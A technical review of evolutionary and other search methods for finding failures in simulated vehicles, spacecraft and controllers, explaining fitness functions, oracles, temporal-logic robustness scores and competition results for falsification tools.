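# Evolutionary search as a safety tester: finding failures in vehicles, controllers and language models

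## How evolutionary search finds failures, and why it must be told what a failure is

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods modelled loosely on natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by copying and altering those that scored well. Engineers usually use it to improve a design, such as a lens or a robot's gait, but safety testers use it to find failures. Their candidates are tests, and a test scores well when it makes the system under test behave badly. The tests might be traffic situations for a self-driving car's software or prompts for a language model.

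Testers need a search because they cannot run every test. *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019) describes a fairly modest highway test. The ego vehicle (the car driven by the software under test) pulls away from a standstill, catches up with a slower car and moves into the middle lane, while another car moves into the same lane behind it. Three other cars each have a starting position between 0 and 300 metres, a starting time between 0 and 3 seconds and a target speed between 80 and 140 km/h, and one of them changes lane at a time between 6 and 13 seconds. These ten numbers define a scenario, or one complete test situation. Trying just ten values for each would take ten billion simulations, and most would be wasted, because in many the ego vehicle never changes lane or the other car does so several seconds too late.

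The usual alternatives are to let an expert pick the tests or to draw them at random. In *Automated Test Case Selection for Flight Systems using Genetic Algorithms*, Barltrop, Clement and colleagues (2010) described the expert's choice as narrow and limited by the expert's assumptions, and random choice as broad but shallow. They proposed a genetic algorithm as a middle ground.

### The loop

Barltrop and colleagues worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on Dawn, a spacecraft launched in 2007 towards Vesta and Ceres. They were testing its fault protection, the software that responds when a component breaks. One test took about two hours on the ground testbed, which allows roughly 360 tests a month if everything goes smoothly, so it mattered a good deal which tests they ran. Their procedure went like this:

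1. Encode. They wrote each scenario as a short list of whole numbers standing for the phase of the mission, the area of the spacecraft, the type of fault and a further detail of the fault. The first population held 15 such lists.
2. Run. The testbed played out each scenario.
3. Score. A script checked a set of indicators, among them whether the software had detected the fault and whether it had overrun its resources. The engineers gave each indicator a weight by hand, and the weighted sum was the score.
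4. Select. The program drew a third of the population, kept the highest scorer as a parent, and repeated the draw until it had enough parents.
5. Recombine. It cut two parents' lists at the same point and swapped the ends, so that a fault from one scenario could turn up in the mission phase of another.
6. Mutate. It occasionally changed a single number. If the result made no sense (a science-instrument fault during launch, when the instruments are off), it redrew the later numbers at random.
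7. Repeat, with the new lists as the next generation, until the time ran out.

The encoding needs care because mutation works as a local search only if a small change to the numbers that encode a scenario makes a small change to the scenario itself. Otherwise, a parent's quality doesn't help predict the quality of its offspring. The Dawn engineers therefore made changes to the later numbers more likely than changes to the mission phase, since a new phase could invalidate all the numbers after it.

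Testing also differs from design in that a tester wants to find every distinct flaw, while a designer needs only one good lens. By default, a genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with near-copies of the best candidate. Barltrop and colleagues countered this by lowering the score of any scenario with many similar neighbours. Later algorithms such as MAP-Elites go further and make variety part of the search itself.

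To see whether the loop beat random choice, they replayed it 1,000 times on results from an earlier Dawn campaign, in which engineers had run every case in a restricted set. The two methods did equally well for the first 15 tests, because the first generation is random. After that, the genetic algorithm was quicker to find the four behaviours scored as worst. The comparison is clean, but it measures how fast the search reaches high scores and can't show that high scores pick out real flaws.

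The idea of using the loop for testing was by then at least 17 years old. Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993), in *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, had used it at the US Naval Research Laboratory to test software controllers for autonomous vehicles. Their genetic algorithm searched for combinations of faults that made the controller behave in noteworthy ways in a vehicle simulator. They used it to find both the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance and the largest set that the vehicle could tolerate without significant loss. These targets need nearly opposite scores, because the first search has to reward poor performance from few faults and the second has to reward good performance despite many. Changing only the score can therefore produce very different tests, even with the same controller, simulator and list of possible faults.

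In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos (2026) evolve faults for a simulated military convoy in which a self-driving vehicle follows a leader. Their algorithm varies the start, length and size of interference with the follower's GPS signal. By the last generation, it had found failures with position offsets as small as 1.1 metres, combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second. They score every run against a fault-free run, on measures such as deviation from the path and excess speed. A mission the follower barely completes therefore scores differently from one it completes cleanly.

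### The oracle and the fitness function

A failure definition consists of two rules, the oracle and the fitness function. The oracle determines, once a test is over, whether it counts as a failure. The fitness function scores how close the test came to failing, and the search uses that score to select tests. People often write the two rules separately, so they can disagree, and the search may then favor tests that score well but that the oracle doesn't count as failures.

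Distance between cars shows how easily this happens. Suppose a tester wants scenarios in which the ego vehicle follows another car too closely. An obvious fitness function is the smallest gap between the two cars at any moment of the run, with smaller gaps counting as better tests. But the gap a car needs depends on speed. Hauer and colleagues therefore subtract the required distance before taking the minimum:

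fitness = minimum over time of [ d(t) − safeDist(t) ]

Here d(t) is the actual distance at time t and safeDist(t) is the distance that safety requires at that same moment. They call the difference the remaining buffer. Take two invented scenarios, each described at its most dangerous moment, with scenario A in slow traffic and scenario B at motorway speed:

| Scenario | Actual gap | Required gap | Remaining buffer | Failure? |
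|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m | 4 m | +2 m | No |
| B | 30 m | 45 m | −15 m | Yes |

A search on raw distance ranks A as more dangerous, because 6 is less than 30. It would breed from A and tend to discard B. The traffic it produced would get slower and tighter, but the car would be doing nothing wrong. A search on the remaining buffer favors B, the only failure of the two.

The required distance has to be subtracted from the gap at every moment, before the minimum is taken. When a car brakes late, the gap is often smallest near the end, when the car is moving slowly and the required distance has already shrunk. The violation happened earlier, when the gap was wider but the car was moving much faster.

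This template also has a built-in oracle. A negative value means that the car broke the safe distance, and the size of the value gives the shortfall in metres. Zero or more means that the car kept the distance throughout. The search and the verdict use the same value, so they can't be inconsistent.

They can still both be wrong, because the formula doesn't specify how to calculate safeDist. Hauer and colleagues leave the tester to choose one of several published models of safe driving. If a more permissive model required 28 metres in scenario B instead of 45, the buffer would be +2 and the scenario would no longer count as a failure, even though the car had driven the same way. The template makes the choice of model explicit but doesn't check whether it is right.

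### Giving the search a direction

The search needs a fitness function because the oracle's yes or no is too coarse to serve as the score. If none of the 15 random scenarios in the first generation causes a failure, all 15 score zero, and selection has no basis for preferring any of them as a parent. Hauer and colleagues make the same point about any constant penalty, which leaves the optimiser performing like random selection. A lucky hit doesn't help much either, because every failure scores the same and a scrape counts for as much as a high-speed crash. The remaining buffer can rank even safe runs, so a drop from +20 to +12 metres counts as progress.

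Even a graded score can give a search little guidance near the best solutions. In 1994 Davies, McMaster and Stark, in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, reported on a genetic algorithm that evolved flight paths for a hostile interceptor, as hard test cases for a simulated fighter escort. The best attack lay within a narrow cone relative to the target, and the search never found it in the time allowed. It used up most of that time discovering that the interceptor had to approach the target, which left little for working out how. Davies and colleagues call such cases "needle-in-the-haystack" problems, where the good region is small and isolated and the score around it offers little guidance. They thought a longer run would have found the attack, but inefficiently. Their desktop Macintosh was part of the difficulty, but faster computers don't remove it. Georgiev,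 Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model writes the mutations as changes to computer code, on 67 mathematical problems. It did best where a smooth score let it improve step by step, and it sometimes struggled elsewhere.

Hauer and colleagues deal with part of this by scoring in stages. Lower scores are better. In their highway test, the safe distance matters only if the ego vehicle moves in behind the right car and the third car changes lane at about the same time. When the positions are right but the timing is off, the score is the mismatch in seconds plus an offset of 1,000. A mismatch of 4 seconds scores 1,004 and one of 2 seconds scores 1,002, so the search favours the better-timed scenario even before safe distance is scored. When both position and timing are right,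 the score is the remaining buffer in metres, so a run with 12 metres to spare scores 12 and a violation by 3 metres scores −3. The large offsets ensure that no badly formed scenario outranks a well-formed one.

They wrote functions of this kind for 24 types of highway collision and near-collision taken from a large study of real driving. This is decent evidence that the templates are flexible enough for the job, but weaker evidence that each function covers everything a safety engineer would care about. The function they print for the lane change measures only the gap to the car ahead in the new lane, and only while the ego vehicle is changing lanes. The ego vehicle could come dangerously close to the slow car it was about to overtake without affecting the safety score.

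Staging puts the goals in a fixed order, but some goals have no natural order. The Dawn engineers combined theirs in a weighted sum, which meant deciding in advance how many resource overruns were equivalent to one undetected fault. Pareto search avoids that decision by keeping the scores separate. One scenario beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Suppose scenario P has the cars in perfect position but is 5 seconds off in timing, Q is 8 metres out of position and 1 second off, and R is 8 metres out and 5 seconds off. P and Q both beat R, but neither beats the other, so the search keeps both, and recombination may later combine P's positions with Q's timing. NSGA-II, the common algorithm of this kind, returns a set of scenarios with different trade-offs. The tester still has to choose the objectives, and the search can't select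 for a kind of danger that none of them measures.

### Finding failures and proving there are none

This procedure is a form of falsification, which means searching for an input that violates a stated requirement. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) contrast it with formal verification, which reasons mathematically about a model of the system and can prove that no failing input exists. Formal verification scales badly to systems as large as a complete driving stack. Falsification treats the system as a black box, so the tester only has to supply a scenario and observe what happens. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes the same distinction. It places falsification among the sampling methods and reachability analysis, which works out every state a system could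 enter, among the formal ones.

A single scenario with a buffer of −15 metres refutes the claim that the car always keeps its distance, at least in the simulator, but ten thousand scenarios with positive buffers do not prove it. Hauer and colleagues would still use the search to argue for safety, because they consider the car safe if it stays within its limits even in the worst-case scenario. That inference is sound for the scenarios the ten numbers can describe, provided that the search has found the worst one, which they say it would do "in the ideal case". But a genetic algorithm stops when time runs out or when it no longer improves, and neither shows whether a worse scenario lies in a region it never sampled. How much reassurance an unsuccessful search offers is a separate statistical question.

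Even a failure that the search finds may need rechecking. Barltrop and colleagues were surprised to find that the same Dawn scenario, run twice, did not always give the same result, so they had to rerun cases that looked suspicious.

### High scores for the wrong reason

Selection keeps whatever scores well, however it earned the score. If an unintended way to score well is easier to reach than the one the designer had in mind, the population will usually end up using it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of surprises in evolutionary computing, many of them of this sort. The accounts were selected as the best stories, so they don't show how often the problem occurs, though the contributors suspect it is the most common surprise in their field.

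In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt was evolving control software for the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software varies the braking pressure on two drums attached to it. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to be hard and take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some candidates were producing simulated forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored values rolled over to zero. The calculated stress was then also zero, so these candidates received perfect scores for landings that would have torn the aircraft apart.

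Feldt was trying to design a good controller, so the overflow gave him false successes. A tester who used the same simulator to look for dangerous landings, and scored tests higher for higher force, would miss the worst cases, because the overflow would record their force as zero and selection would discard them. Feldt concluded from the episode that evolution could find bugs in software, and Lehman and colleagues note that others later counted his work among the beginnings of search-based software engineering.

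Newer systems still have this problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that uses AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimises whatever its scoring code measures. It also describes checking whether an apparently perfect score came from a weak set of test cases or a defect in the scoring.

Safety testing can just as easily produce the opposite error, a false failure. Davies and colleagues first scored their interceptor only on its distance to the target, and the search quickly converged on flight paths that went below zero altitude. They added a penalty for such paths and took realistic limits on speed and other values from a Jane's reference manual. A penalty still uses computing time on scenarios that no aircraft could fly. They also recommended a better remedy, building the limits into the encoding so that an impossible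 flight path could never enter the population.

The Dawn campaign had a subtler version of this problem. A bug in the testbed kept ending runs early, and the team completed only 94 distinct scenarios in two weeks, having hoped for at least 1,000 over three months. They then looked for scenario features that had become at least twice as common in the population as chance would predict, since these might point to flaws in the spacecraft. Six of the twelve they found were due to errors in the scoring scripts: one script misjudged the spacecraft's downlink to Earth, and another applied too strict a check on where the spacecraft pointed relative to the Sun. Barltrop and colleagues counted this as a success because the method had found real bugs, and in a sense it was. But the bugs were in the team's own definition of a failure, and much of the search had gone into exposing them. Most of the other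 features involved hardware settings that the mission's operating rules class as risky, or configuration steps that the system had failed to complete. The team was still investigating those when it published.

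## Controllers tested against written requirements

The Dawn engineers wrote their failure definition as a set of scripts, some of which contained errors. Engineers who test controllers, the software that runs machines such as engines and aircraft, often write each requirement as a logical formula instead. A program then computes both the verdict and the score from the formula, so the oracle and the fitness function identify the same runs as failures. The score can still misdirect the search, and researchers have extensively studied why this happens and what to do about it.

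Much of that research uses the same test subject, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Researchers adapted it from a model by MathWorks, which makes the Simulink simulation software. Its inputs are a throttle between 0 and 100 and a brake between 0 and 325, and both can be applied at once. The controller picks one of four gears, and the simulator records road speed, engine speed and gear. Researchers commonly let each pedal change position only every five seconds, so a scenario for a 30-second drive is a list of twelve numbers, six for the throttle and six for the brake.

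The transmission can break one of the benchmark's requirements without being faulty. One requirement is that the car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, and a driver can break it by keeping the throttle down. Researchers use such requirements because they know that a violation exists and can compare how quickly different searches find it. An engineer can therefore learn very little about transmissions from the results.

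### From a formula to a score

Signal temporal logic is a language for statements about quantities that change over time. A formula starts from simple comparisons such as "speed < 120" and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". It also has time operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a window in seconds. The first two transmission requirements, known as AT1 and AT2, need one operator each:

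- AT1: always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed < 120
- AT2: always, from 0 to 10 seconds, engine speed < 4,750 rpm

Other requirements are more complex. Under the AT5 requirements, the transmission must stay in a given gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The AT6 requirements are conditional. AT6a, for instance, requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds.

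The robustness value of a run is a number that is positive if the requirement held and negative if the run violated it. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, give the usual rules for computing it, with ρ(A) standing for the robustness value of statement A:

| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| speed < 120, at time t | 120 − speed(t) |
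| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A, within a window | the smallest ρ(A) in the window |
| eventually A, within a window | the largest ρ(A) in the window |
| if A then B | the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B) |

"Always" takes the smallest value because a single violation breaks the requirement. The safe-distance template for highway tests works the same way. "Eventually" takes the largest value because the condition only has to hold once. If the engine has to reach 2,000 rpm at some point and peaks at 1,700, the value is −300. The last row follows from the others because "if A then B" means "not A, or B" in logic.

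The name comes from the guarantee that a run with a value of 10 keeps its verdict as long as no signal changes by 10 or more at any moment. A change of 10 in road speed therefore counts the same as a change of 10 rpm in engine speed, which causes problems later.

Two formulas can also pass and fail exactly the same runs but give different scores. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, encountered this at Volvo. Engineers there were more used to drawing requirements as block diagrams than to writing temporal logic, so the researchers built a program to translate the diagrams into formulas. If the program translates the comparisons inside a diagram, the formula gives a graded score. If it treats the whole diagram as a closed box with an output of 1 or 0, the formula becomes "the output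 is not 0", which fails on the same runs but has only two possible scores. The search then cannot distinguish a near miss from a safe run. The researchers translated 94 requirements for two Volvo models, one of an electric motor and one of a battery. The motor's formulas contained 61 operators on average, and the longest had 336, so these difficulties have far more places to arise in real requirements than in the benchmark.

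### Margins in different units

Suppose an engineer joins AT1 and AT2 with "and". In run A, the car peaks at a speed of 110 and the engine at 4,700 rpm, each within its own time window. The margins are 10 and 50, and the rule for "and" takes the smaller, so the robustness value is 10. This value depends only on road speed, although engine speed is about 1% below its limit and road speed is about 8% below its limit. Engine speed could rise by another 39 rpm without changing the score.

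Dividing each margin by its limit before taking the minimum changes which run the search prefers. Here are run A and two invented mutants of it:

| Run | Peak speed | Peak engine speed | Margins | Standard value | Value after dividing by the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 4,700 | 10 and 50 | 10 | 0.011 |
| B | 112 | 4,600 | 8 and 150 | 8 | 0.032 |
| C | 108 | 4,735 | 12 and 15 | 12 | 0.003 |

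A lower score means a test is closer to failure, so the standard score ranks B first and C last, and the divided score reverses the order. A search using the standard score would breed from B and move towards higher road speeds, while one using the divided score would breed from C and push the engine over 4,750 rpm. The oracle gives the same verdict with either score, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

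Competition results suggest that C is the better parent. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest results, from a friendly yearly contest between falsification tools. Random search broke the engine limit in all ten trials, after 19 simulations on average. It never broke the speed limit, even with 1,500 simulations per trial. The standard score therefore points the search towards the much harder of the two ways to fail.

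Dividing by the limit is still a rough fix. The last 1% of engine speed may be harder or easier to gain than the last 1% of road speed, and some limits are zero. For example, another ARCH-COMP benchmark requires an F-16 fighter to keep its altitude above 0, so an engineer would have to divide by something else, such as the range of altitudes the aircraft can reach.

Peltomäki and Porres also scale by ranges, but they do so because their search uses neural networks, which learn better from scores between 0 and 1. They first compute the standard value, then find which comparison it came from and divide by the largest margin that comparison allows. In one of their examples, a car must stay below a speed of 50 for ten seconds or its engine must exceed 2,700 rpm at some point. A car that never exceeds a speed of 5 has a margin of 45. Dividing that by the largest engine-speed margin, 2,100, gives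 about 0.02, which looks like a near miss. Their method divides by 50 and gives 0.9, which is sensible for a very safe run. But because their method picks the comparison before it scales, it would still score runs A, B and C on road speed alone and still rank B first.

The tool ForeSee avoids comparing the two margins by optimising only one at a time. It treats the formula as a tree and chooses a branch, such as the engine-speed part, whose margin it then optimises. A tree search uses the results to select which branches get more simulations.

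### Where the score stops helping

ForeSee optimises with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm for lists of numbers. CMA-ES samples each generation around its current best guess, then shifts and reshapes the sampling distribution towards the candidates that scored well. This works when neighbouring scenarios have different scores and the better ones lie in the direction of a failure. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (Ernst and Fejlek, 2024) tests it on transmission requirements where neither condition can be assumed.

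The engine breaks the first requirement if it reaches 4,770 rpm and then drops to 1,000 rpm or less within a second. CMA-ES found a way to do this in 12 of 50 runs, with 2,500 simulations per run. A second version of the requirement used "and" to add a condition about road speed. Any scenario that broke the original requirement also broke this one, so the task was no harder in principle, but none of the runs succeeded. The cause was probably scale again. Margins for road speed are in the tens, while margins for engine speed are often in the hundreds or thousands, so the smaller of the two margins was mostly the one for road speed.

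Gears cause a different problem because they take only whole values. Another requirement in the same study forbids a drive that passes a speed of 50 in the first ten seconds, drops to first gear in the next ten, and reaches fourth gear in the last ten. A slightly different throttle setting usually leads to the same gears, and often to the same score. CMA-ES almost always stopped immediately because all the neighbouring scenarios scored the same.

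A robustness value that leads the search in the wrong direction can be worse than one that gives no direction. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues demonstrated this with a small artificial system. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and fails only if both are at least 0.9, a corner covering 1% of the input square. Everywhere else, the robustness value gets smaller as the inputs approach 0. It is 4 when both inputs are 0 and more than 14 just outside the failing corner, so a search that minimizes it moves away from the failure. Simulated annealing, a solver that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, found the corner in 3 of 20 attempts. When they replaced the robustness value with 100 for every safe run and −100 for every failure, the same solver found the corner in all 20.

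Conditional requirements cause another problem, because a run can satisfy them without testing anything. For example, in a test of AT6a, the car might reach a speed of 40 within four seconds while the engine peaks at 4,500 rpm. The speed is 5 over the limit in the "then" part, but the engine is 1,500 rpm over the limit in the "if" part, so the requirement doesn't apply. The rule takes the larger number and gives a robustness value of 1,500, which looks like a large safety margin.

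The search can lower that number by reducing the engine speed, which eventually makes the condition apply. But road speed doesn't affect the score until the engine's peak is within a few dozen rpm of 3,000. The simplest way to slow the engine is to ease off the throttle, which also slows the car. A violation needs enough throttle to reach 35 in time, but not enough to take the engine past 3,000 rpm. A search can easily overshoot into gentle drives that satisfy both halves of the requirement.

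In the gear-change requirements, the "if" part is an event. A drive that never shifts back down into first gear trivially satisfies the rule for first gear, and its score may not indicate how to cause the shift. A tester who reads only the verdict could count such drives as evidence that the controller passed.

### Changing the score

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues replaced the minimum with what they call additive semantics. When two statements both hold, with margins x and y, the value of "A and B" becomes

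1 / (1/x + 1/y)

which is the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. The smaller margin still counts for most, but a change in either one changes the result. For run A, with margins of 10 and 50, it gives 8.3. Run B scores 7.6 and run C scores 6.7, so C now ranks first without any division by limits. That is partly luck, since C's two raw margins happen to be close together. With a margin of 1,000 rpm, engine speed would barely affect the sum.

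They apply the same idea to "always", adding up the effect of every moment instead of keeping only the worst. Suppose a requirement holds for a full minute with a margin of 3, apart from a one-second dip to 1. Another such dip leaves the minimum unchanged but lowers the additive value from 0.048 to 0.047, so the search can use the change as a sign of progress. The additive score can also rank runs wrongly. A run with a margin of 6, apart from a one-second dip to 0.2, comes closest to failing of the three, but its score of 0.067 ranks it as the safest because the other 59 seconds outweigh the dip.

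For "if A then B", the additive rule adds the numbers for the two parts, where the standard rule keeps the larger. It also multiplies the first number by a constant, which encourages the search to make the "if" part true before it works on the "then" part. In an AT6a run where the engine peaks at 3,200 rpm, the standard value is 200 whether the car reaches a speed of 30 or 33, but the additive value is 3 lower at 33.

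They compared the standard, additive and constant scores on the transmission model. Each score had 20 attempts per requirement, with at most 1,000 simulations in each, and the solver was simulated annealing throughout. These are four of their requirements, with the number of successful attempts:

| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine reaches 2,000 rpm at some point in 40 seconds | 14 | 20 | 0 |
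| Every gear lasts at least 1 second after a shift | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| A set sequence of gears in five time windows | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| In fourth gear, with the throttle between 45 and 50, the engine stays below 3,500 rpm | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The last row shows the benefit of handling the "if" part well, because most drives never combine fourth gear with that narrow throttle range. But with the limit in the same requirement lowered to 3,000 rpm, all three scores succeeded every time, and the constant score was quickest, averaging 10 simulations. In the second row, additive scoring did clearly worse than no guidance. The additive score is therefore useful for some formulas but isn't a safe new default.

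Ernst and Fejlek searched without a robustness value. Their method picks a random target, such as a speed of 90 at 12 seconds, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, and randomly changes some of that run's inputs. Many targets are closest to isolated runs at the edge of what the search has reached, so the method keeps extending into unfamiliar behaviour. It uses the formula only to check whether a run failed.

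The tests of the new method covered 40 transmission requirements, with ten runs each and up to 10,000 simulations per run. The method succeeded in 385 of the 400 runs, against 237 for uniform random search. A second kind of random search, which draws the extreme pedal positions most often, then the midpoint, then finer fractions, succeeded in 359. So most of the improvement over uniform random search could be achieved just by pressing the pedals all the way more often. The new method's result also depended on which outputs it explored, and the simplest version succeeded in only 339 runs when it explored gear alone.

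### How the searches compare

In ARCH-COMP, teams run their own tools and submit the inputs they believe break each requirement, and an organiser reruns those inputs to check. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The table gives the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues for four transmission requirements, with pedal positions that change at most every five seconds. AT54 is the gear-change rule for fourth gear, and AT6b resembles AT6a but sets a speed limit of 50 over 8 seconds. Each cell shows the number of successful trials, with their average number of simulations in brackets.

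| Search | AT1 | AT2 | AT54 | AT6b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 10 (19) | 10 (48) | 10 (472) |
| ForeSee (evolutionary, CMA-ES) | 8 (473) | 7 (52) | 10 (40) | 10 (252) |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (14) | 10 (37) | 6 (782) |
| FlexiFal (decision tree) | no result | 10 (64) | 10 (103) | 10 (265) |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 (31) | 10 (21) | 10 (23) | 10 (53) |
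| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (161) | 9 (317) |

Random search does well on every requirement except AT1. Exceeding a speed of 120 within 20 seconds requires high throttle and low brake for most of that time, which independent random draws rarely produce. Evolutionary search can build up this pattern gradually, and ForeSee succeeded in 8 trials. But on AT2, where violations are common, ForeSee failed in 3 trials and random search in none. A search that concentrates on one promising area can miss an easy failure elsewhere.

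ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next test. The comparison is unfair to ConBO-LS because it had 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements together, while its rivals had 1,500 for each. Part-X, a related method from the same toolbox, splits the input space into regions and fits a statistical model to each. It found a violation of AT1 in all ten trials, after 31 simulations on average. Part-X also estimates what share of all inputs would fail. For the second-gear rule, it put the upper limit of that share at zero, at 95% confidence, even though it had found a violation in every trial. Khandait and colleagues report these estimates but don't analyse them in depth.

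CRLFal has the best record in the table, with a budget of only 100 simulations. It chooses the pedal positions during the drive and receives a reward after each step based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. The other methods receive one score for a whole drive and must infer which of the twelve inputs was responsible for it.

GLLMPro gives GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, the formula and the scores of earlier tests, and asks it to propose inputs. In every trial, GLLMPro found violations of AT1 and AT2 with its first simulation. The prompts kept the original signal names, and knowing what a throttle does is enough to suggest pressing it first. The benchmark has been public for more than a decade, so GPT-5 may have been trained on it. On the fourth-gear rule, where general knowledge about cars helps less, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random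 search.

For ATheNA, another entrant, the team studied the model and wrote an extra score by hand for each requirement. The score for AT1 rewards high throttle and low brake, which is close to the input needed to violate the requirement. ATheNA still failed in all ten trials because its solver, simulated annealing, made poor use of the score.

FlexiFal builds a surrogate, a model that imitates the system but takes less computation to run. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes two versions. The competition version simulates some random scenarios and fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the inputs. It then finds the branch with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if none is negative, and extracts the conditions that lead to it, such as "first throttle value above 80". It simulates new random scenarios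 that meet those conditions and refits the tree if none of them fails. The other version trains a neural network on simulated drives and attacks it with existing methods for fooling image classifiers. For the transmission, training the network took 10 million data points and four hours.

OGAN, the algorithm by Peltomäki and Porres, trains two neural networks during the search. One learns to predict the robustness value of a scenario. The other generates scenarios and learns to make that prediction as low as possible. OGAN runs the most promising of these on the real simulator, adds the result to the training data and trains both networks again. With 300 simulations per attempt and 50 attempts per requirement, it compared with random search as follows:

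| Requirement | Random search succeeded | OGAN succeeded | OGAN's average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 0% | 82% | 119 |
| AT6a | 50% | 100% | 88 |
| AT6b | 16% | 100% | 132 |
| If the engine stays below 4,500 rpm for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 80 for the same 30 seconds | 86% | 88% | 106 |

Peltomäki and Porres left out requirements that random search breaks easily, including AT2 and the gear-change rules, so their selection favours guided methods. Training also slows OGAN down. An average AT1 attempt took 287 seconds, against 142 for random search, and OGAN spent only about a third of its time running simulations. This overhead matters a lot here because a simulation takes half a second, but it would matter little if each one took minutes.

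They also compared OGAN with published results for CMA-ES under the same limit of 300 simulations. On a rule that the car must not hold a speed between 50 and 60 from second 10 to second 30, CMA-ES found a violation every time and OGAN found one in 48% of attempts. CMA-ES also did better on the other two requirements compared, but by smaller margins. However, CMA-ES failed in all 50 of Ernst and Fejlek's runs after they added a second condition.

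Small differences in the competition tables mean little. By Peltomäki and Porres's calculation, 8 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 53% and 97%. The comparison also depends on which tools enter. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait and colleagues, 2025) includes FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the car's motion and computes the worst drive that model allows. Under looser rules for the pedal inputs, FReaK broke AT1 in all ten trials, after about 5 simulations on average, but it didn't enter in 2026. The simulation counts also leave out setup work, such as the trial and error FlexiFal's team used to choose how much data to start from.

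The organisers' checks found disputed failures. The tool FalCAuN examines a drive only at separate points in time, so it can miss an event between two points and report that it never happened. Some of the violations it reported disappeared when rerun. In a fuel-control benchmark, the checker rejected another tool's inputs because the results file had rounded the throttle angle up from a slightly lower value to exactly 61.2 degrees, a value the rules forbid.

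Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2026 because no tool was clearly ahead of all the others. *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) tested four solvers with each of three scores and found that the best choice of each depends on both the model and the requirement. Graded scores usually beat a plain yes or no, but an engineer can't tell in advance whether they will for a new controller. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues therefore recommend always running an unguided search alongside the guided one. The unguided search is easy to set up, and it did just as well for several of their requirements.

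## Parking and driver-assistance functions tested with different scores

Besides the transmission benchmark, researchers have run evolutionary searches on functions from industry, such as automated parking and emergency braking, and could sometimes show the failures to the engineers who worked on those functions. Several of these studies changed only the score and kept the system fixed, so differences in the failures they found come from the score.

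### Two scores for a parking manoeuvre

An early comparison came from a research group that included the carmaker DaimlerChrysler. In *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation*, Bühler and Wegener (2004) used a search to vary the parking situation and scored each test by the quality of the system's manoeuvre. They tried two scores, a distance criterion and an area criterion. The search converged faster with the area criterion, and they recommended it as an efficient way to find functional errors.

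Broadly, a distance criterion measures how close the car came to an obstacle, and an area criterion measures how much space lay between the car and the obstacles. The area criterion probably converged faster because the smallest distance depends on a single point of the manoeuvre. For example, two hypothetical manoeuvres might both pass within 20 cm of a parked car. In the first, the gap stays at 20 cm for three metres, and in the second it's 20 cm at one corner and 60 cm everywhere else. The distance criterion scores them the same. The area criterion favours the first, which has many more places where a slightly narrower parking space would cause a scrape. The area score also changes whenever any part of the path changes, so it can guide the search even when a mutation doesn't affect the smallest gap. Additive scores for temporal-logic requirements have the same advantage over scores based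 on the minimum.

Another weakness they share is that a car that clips a bumper but otherwise leaves plenty of room can have a larger area than one that parks tightly and touches nothing. A search based on area alone would select the manoeuvre without contact, so the tester still needs a separate rule for contact.

The effect of a score can be large or negligible, even within one tool. ATheNA, the falsification tool with hand-written scores, combines each one with an automatic robustness value, and a parameter sets the balance between the two. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (2022) varied that parameter on 39 combinations of a requirement and a set of assumptions about the inputs. In 34 of them, the balance changed the share of runs that found a failure. The gap between the best and worst settings ranged from 2 to 62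 percentage points and averaged 23.6. For the transmission's speed limit, four settings tied for best.

Parking systems are now on sale, but they still have collisions. Bu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found that testing methods designed for public roads don't fit parking, so in *APSFUZZ* they built a new simulation-based tester for parking systems.

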